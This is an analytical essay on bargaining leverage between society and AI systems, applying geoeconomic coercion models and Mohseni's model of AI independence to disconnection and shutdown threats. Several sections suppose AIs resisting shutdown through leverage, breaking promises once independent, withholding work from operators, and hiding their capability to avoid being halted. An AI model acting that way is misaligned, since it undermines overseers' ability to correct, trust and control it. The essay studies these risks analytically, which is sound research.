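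| Situation | Which side loses more | How secure the judgement is |
|---|---|---|
| One provider lost for hours | The provider's AI, as a share of its future | Secure, but the share is tiny and the practical harm falls on users and owners |
| All frontier models lost for a month | The AI, as a share; society, in money and health | Fairly secure, unless damage to society lasts long after the models return |
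| Permanent separation from today's AI | The AI | Very secure for capacity; whether that loss matters morally is unknown |
| Permanent separation from AI that maintains its own supply | Society, if the AI's independence is complete or nearly so | Conditional, because no such AI exists and a small remaining need for people could reverse the order |

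## Whether the side that loses less has more power

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. By that definition, the side that would lose less from a separation has power only if it can credibly threaten one and the other side would rather give in than suffer it. If society and today's AI systems separated permanently, the AI side would lose nearly all of its future capacity and society would probably lose far less, but that difference alone wouldn't give society power over the AI systems.

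### Why a smaller loss should help

Hirschman wrote his 1945 book after Nazi Germany had used trade to pressure its smaller neighbours. Both sides gained from the trade, but the neighbours would have lost more if it had stopped, so they had a reason to do as Germany asked. Keohane and Nye similarly argued that the less vulnerable party has a potential bargaining advantage.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, turn the idea into a formula. A target will comply only if complying costs it less than refusing, so its loss from a break sets the limit on what anyone can demand. If the threat is to withdraw goods that make up a share w of the target's spending, the loss is

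β/(s − 1) × log(1/(1 − w))

where s is the elasticity of substitution, assumed to be above 1, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when returns to extra production fall faster. Apart from β, this is the earlier formula for removing AI completely, written in logarithms. Suppose AI's share of spending is 2 percent and β is 0.8. At an elasticity of 1.2, a supplier that controlled all AI could demand concessions as costly to the target as losing about 8 percent of its output. At an elasticity of 5, the limit would be 0.4 percent.

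A threat also has to be believable, which is difficult if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. A country that stops selling to one customer has to find another and may have to accept a lower price. Clayton and colleagues point out that the country might carry out its threat anyway, because backing down would encourage its other trading partners to ignore its threats. The less dependent side can make believable threats more easily. An AI company with thousands of customers could cut off one small bank and lose very little, while the bank's threat to leave would hardly worry the company.

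### Control of inputs that are hard to replace

A country can demand more if it threatens to end several relationships at once. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace the power of countries such as the United States and China to these joint threats. In their example, a target that refuses one demand loses access to both the dollar-based financial system and advanced semiconductors. A government might similarly threaten to cut off a foreign bank's AI models, cloud service and dollar payments together.

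The effect of a threat also depends on the share of supply behind it, though far from proportionally. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) calculate how much the effective price of a bundle of foreign inputs rises when some suppliers withdraw. If those suppliers had a share ω of the bundle, the price is multiplied by (1/(1 − ω)) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers. They use an elasticity of 1.78 for finance and 6 for everything else, which gives the following results.

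| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Price of foreign finance | Price of other foreign goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times as high | 1.15 times as high |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |

Buyers turn to domestic suppliers where they can, so they don't pay 47 times as much. But the table shows why even a small alternative source is worth having. If a tenth of foreign finance, rather than a twentieth, comes from suppliers that aren't part of the threat, the price rise is less than half as large.

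The estimates for real countries use data for 2019 and measure lost profits among firms in the target country. The United States alone could have reduced those profits by about 13 percent in Mexico but by less than 1 percent in China. With its allies, it could have reduced them by about 31 percent in the United Arab Emirates, mostly by withholding finance. Losses of GDP would be smaller. The estimates account for firms looking for substitutes, so they are closer to measuring vulnerability than sensitivity.

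Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on financial services. Their tables support a weaker claim for the United States acting alone, because goods and other services account for most of its estimated power over 32 of the 36 countries listed. Finance still contributes far more than its size suggests. It averages about 5 percent of countries' spending but supplies more than a quarter of American power over Mexico.

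Russia reduced its exposure after 2014 by developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. They also argue that a powerful country can preserve its power by committing to limit its demands, since countries that fear coercion build alternatives.

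By this reasoning, one AI company has little power over an Australian bank that can easily switch to a rival, but a government that could coordinate every American developer might have a lot. Running a model on the bank's own computers would reduce the government's power, even if the model could handle only a tenth of the work, provided the bank used it for its most important payments.

### When the price already reflects the threat

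The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) that being less dependent doesn't by itself bring political influence. The two sides have already bargained over the terms of their economic relationship, and those terms reflect the stronger side's advantage. To get a political concession as well, the stronger side has to offer something in return, and both sides must prefer the wider deal to the economic deal alone.

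Take the earlier example of a bank that pays an AI company $10 million a year for a service that is worth $15 million to the bank and costs the company $6 million to provide. Suppose the two sides bargained hard over the fee, and the company now wants the bank to lobby against a new AI law. Lobbying would cost the bank $1 million. The company could threaten to withdraw the service, but both sides already took that threat into account when they agreed on the fee. It can still offer a discount of just over $1 million, but it gains from this only if the lobbying is worth more to it than the discount. If the lobbying is worth $500,000 to the company, there is no deal, however much more the bank would lose than the company if the service ended.

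Wagner therefore concludes that whether a party can gain political influence doesn't depend on how uneven the relationship is or which side depends more. A less dependent party may have no influence, and a more dependent one may be able to bargain for some. Hirschman also came to doubt, for different reasons, that trade gave as much influence as his book had implied.

This conflicts less with the estimates of American power than it seems to. The model behind those estimates assumes that suppliers sell at cost, so they have not used any of their leverage to raise prices. Clayton and colleagues also count payments as something a powerful country can demand. They therefore measure the most a threat could extract, while Wagner asks what is left to extract after one side has used its strength to get better terms.

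Those who control access to AI may still have much unused bargaining power. In 2024 Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI was about fourteen times what four leading developers earned from their American sales. Competition probably explains part of the gap, since a company that raised its price would lose customers to its rivals. A government that controlled access to all the companies' AI systems wouldn't face that limit.

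Dependence can also grow after the parties agree on terms. If the bank closes its payments department a year after signing the contract, the service becomes harder to replace while the fee stays the same. The company then has unused leverage until the two renegotiate.

Wagner's argument applies differently to a model and the people who run it. Operators already choose a model's tasks and how much computing power it gets. If it does everything they ask, threatening to switch it off gains them nothing. The threat matters only if the model acts on goals of its own and withholds some of what they ask for.

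### Who could give the order, and who would pay

Society as a whole can't threaten to disconnect its AI systems, because no single person or body has authority over all of them. A bank's board can cancel a contract, a data centre's operator can cut power to its servers, and a regulator can block a service, as Italy's did in 2023. The US government took two Anthropic models out of use in June 2026 with an order that barred foreign nationals. Disconnecting every system would require many such decisions in several countries. Participants in RAND's crisis exercises doubted that even one government could shut down large numbers of computer-controlled systems. A threat to stop one model is therefore more credible than a threat to stop them all, although stopping one would do the AI side much less damage.

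The people who order a shutdown may lose little from it. Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the June 2026 order, and the government let approved companies and agencies use one model again before ordinary users regained access to the other. Exemptions like this make a shutdown easier to sustain, because they protect some of the organisations that could press the government to end it.

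In *Comment*, Frieden (2026) argues that sanctions are credible only if the government imposing them can withstand pressure from the people they hurt at home. Suppose society would lose less than the AI side from a general withdrawal of AI, but most of society's loss would fall on hospitals, banks and investors in AI companies. These groups would have reason to lobby for the service's return, and anyone who expected them to succeed wouldn't take the threat of withdrawal seriously.

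Frieden adds that a threat has to affect whoever can block the concession. If a country's army is blocking it, cutting the government's aid may achieve nothing unless the army suffers too. Similarly, a regulator who wants an AI company to train its models differently has to threaten something the company's managers care about, and turning off one old model for a weekend might not be enough.

### Hardship, division and force

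Keohane and Nye never thought that being less dependent translated directly into results. The more dependent side can still get its way if it is more willing to suffer. People who believed that an AI system might kill thousands would probably accept months of disruption to stop it, but far fewer would accept a week of delayed payments to win a dispute over fees. It is hard to say what suffering would mean for an AI system. A model whose stored weights survive may lose almost nothing from a month without power, so the threat of a short shutdown could be weak even though the model would stop working completely.

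Internal division also weakens a side. A bank that disconnects its AI while its competitors keep theirs may lose customers, so each bank would prefer the others to go first. The AI side may be divided as well, since one company's models gain users when another's disappear. Copies of a single model could be more united, but this is uncertain because the same model's preferences change with the setting where it works.

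Force can override economic leverage. Keohane and Nye give the example of the American embargo on Japan in 1940 and 1941. Japan was highly vulnerable to the embargo and responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. A state can likewise send police into a data centre whether or not its economy relies on the models inside. An AI system that could disable a power grid would also have leverage over people, even if it still needed them to maintain its chips.

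### What an AI would accept

In Mohseni's model, people can be the side that would lose less and still have too little power. The model uses four quantities to determine whether the AI would lose enough from a break to give people what they need.

- The needed share is the fraction of all resources that people must have to be as well off as they were before AI.
- AI independence is, as before, the fraction of the AI's output that would remain without people.
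- The cost humans can impose is the further output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.
- The cost humans would bear is the fraction of their welfare before AI that they would lose if bargaining failed.

Call the AI's output 1 when it has all the resources and people's full cooperation. If it leaves people a share x in return for that cooperation, it produces 1 − x. If bargaining fails, it reaches its disagreement point, which is what a side has once cooperation stops. For the AI, that is its independence minus the cost humans can impose. An AI that cares nothing for people accepts a deal only if the deal leaves it with more than its disagreement point, so it will give them the needed share only if

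needed share < (1 − AI independence) + cost humans can impose

The term in brackets is the AI's dependence on people. This simple form applies when the needed share is also enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going. If keeping them going takes a larger share, Mohseni uses that share instead.

Suppose the needed share is 0.2. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, that means AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. A deal that leaves people as well off as before gives the AI 0.8. If the AI's independence is 0.7, a break would leave it with 0.7 at most, so it does better by accepting the deal. If its independence is 0.8, it gains nothing by accepting, and its dependence on people is no longer enough on its own to secure the deal.

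| AI independence | AI's dependence on people | Cost people must be able to impose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.2 |

At an independence of 0.8, the AI would still permanently lose a fifth of its output if it separated from people, while society lost at most about 7 percent in the previous section's two illustrations. People would have less to lose, yet they couldn't get the fifth of all resources that they need.

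The condition doesn't directly depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. Capability can still matter by changing how much damage people can do as a share of the AI's output. Suppose people could destroy equipment that produced a fifth of that output. If the AI's output grew tenfold and they could still destroy only the same amount, the damage would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 of its output.

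### What people would actually get

Meeting the condition makes an acceptable deal possible but doesn't guarantee that people get it. The loss humans would bear affects their share by lowering their disagreement point, even though it is not part of the condition. The AI's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed, also affects the human share.

If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either what they would have after a break or what the AI must give them to keep them working, whichever is larger. If a break would leave them with half the welfare they had before AI, and the AI could keep them working for even less, it could offer them little more than that half, even if it depended on them completely.

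Mohseni illustrates this with an invented path on which the AI becomes more independent and also gains bargaining power. The needed share is one third, so the condition holds until independence reaches about 0.67. But people fall below their former welfare when independence is only about 0.34. In a wider test of 16,384 combinations of settings, the condition held in 62 percent, and in 37 percent people ended up better off without any care from the AI. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

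The model's most questionable assumption for disconnection today is that the AI would have all the resources after a break. People now own the data centres and power stations. In the model, their ability to keep these facilities counts as a loss they can impose on the AI, and it can be very large. An AI with an independence of 0.9 that lost half its resources would produce 0.45, so it would accept any deal that left people with less than 0.55.

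Mohseni also treats people and AI systems as one party each in most of the analysis, and assumes that the AI acts as if it has goals that could differ from ours. Mohseni further assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, but this might never happen if new tasks for people kept appearing. An AI that cared enough about people could also leave them the share they need even if they had no leverage. But if its appetite for resources had no limit, the care required would approach complete alignment with people as its capability grew.

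### Promises that an AI might not keep

People who expect to lose leverage may want to use it early. Suppose they can halt the development of more independent AI this year but not in ten years. The AI could promise to keep giving them a good share of the benefits, and both sides might be better off if development continued. But an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to keep the promise once it no longer needs them. People may therefore halt development even though this leaves both sides worse off. International relations scholars describe a similar commitment problem between countries when one is gaining strength.

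In one of Mohseni's computed examples, which uses invented settings, this kind of wasteful halt occurs in 65 percent of the later situations tested when the AI doesn't care about people. A device that forced the AI to keep its promise would remove the problem. Mohseni argues that people should build one while they can still halt development, because later they would be negotiating over it from a weaker position. The device would also have to bind a system that might outwit the people enforcing it.

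It may also be hard to tell when people's leverage is running out. If people halt every AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to appear weaker than it is. In the model, this holds whether or not the AI cares about people, as long as hiding is easy enough and capable systems are not too common. Capability tests would then be least reliable when people most needed them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people, which may be harder to disguise.

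### Only a chokepoint keeps its leverage

An AI population that needs tens of millions of workers doesn't necessarily need any particular one of them. Suppose the AI can get the same repairs from technicians in any of three countries. If one group asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can offer to do the work for slightly less. These offers fall until each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the repairs.

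Mohseni proves this for identical groups that don't coordinate. A union of all three could avoid it by agreeing not to undercut one another, and so could a single group with a skill nobody else had. Competition between AIs would also help people, because rival systems would bid for their cooperation. But no AI would offer more than that cooperation was worth to it, so the people's share couldn't exceed the AI's dependence on them.

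Taiwan and Nvidia probably have the most leverage today, because they dominate the making and sale of advanced chips. Judging by the table of rising prices, that leverage could weaken quickly if a second supplier gained even a tenth of the market, because buyers would have an alternative. But the elasticity for chips may be very different from the one for finance, and a new factory takes years to build.

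This leverage would not automatically benefit everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay better off than before AI until independence reaches 0.92. The rest already need the AI to care about them when independence is 0.5. This difference depends on Mohseni's assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the same advantages as the small group, they would not need the AI's care at 0.5.

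### An AI with no need of people

Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts part of this. If such an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing if bargaining failed and would be as well off as before AI, so losing leverage would do them little harm.

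The argument is weaker if the AI wants things that people also use. It could make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Horse and mule numbers in the United States fell steeply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and this required no hostility toward the animals. Unlike horses, people own property and can organise, but those advantages protect them only while something enforces their ownership.

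Law could provide that enforcement. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that people and AIs could trade repeatedly to their mutual benefit. An AI that expected years of profitable trade would have a reason not to cheat. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

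That exception covers the cases that worry Mohseni most. Legal rights can make repeated trade worthwhile only while people still have something the AI wants. Once they don't, the law has to impose a penalty large enough to change the AI's behaviour, and someone has to be able to enforce it. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI caring about them instead. The proposal is more promising for the period before AI becomes independent, when both sides would still lose if they were disconnected and a record of keeping contracts might make later promises easier to believe.

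### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

The people who could order a disconnection have their own reasons to keep AI running. *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. A government needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken even if the AI remained completely under human control.

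States that depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them, according to work on oil revenue that Mohseni cites. But oil states still need soldiers, teachers and officials, so they show only part of what might happen if AI could do those jobs too. Elections and courts could keep a government responsive for some time after it no longer had economic reasons to be.

Peter Barnett argued in 2026 that dependence on AI makes restraint politically harder. Frieden's point about sanctions suggests one way this could happen, because each new group that relies on AI would also press the government to restore it. If a government suspended models that hospitals had relied on for years, doctors and patients would object as well as the developer's shareholders. A government that also relied on the developer for much of its tax revenue might never order the suspension.
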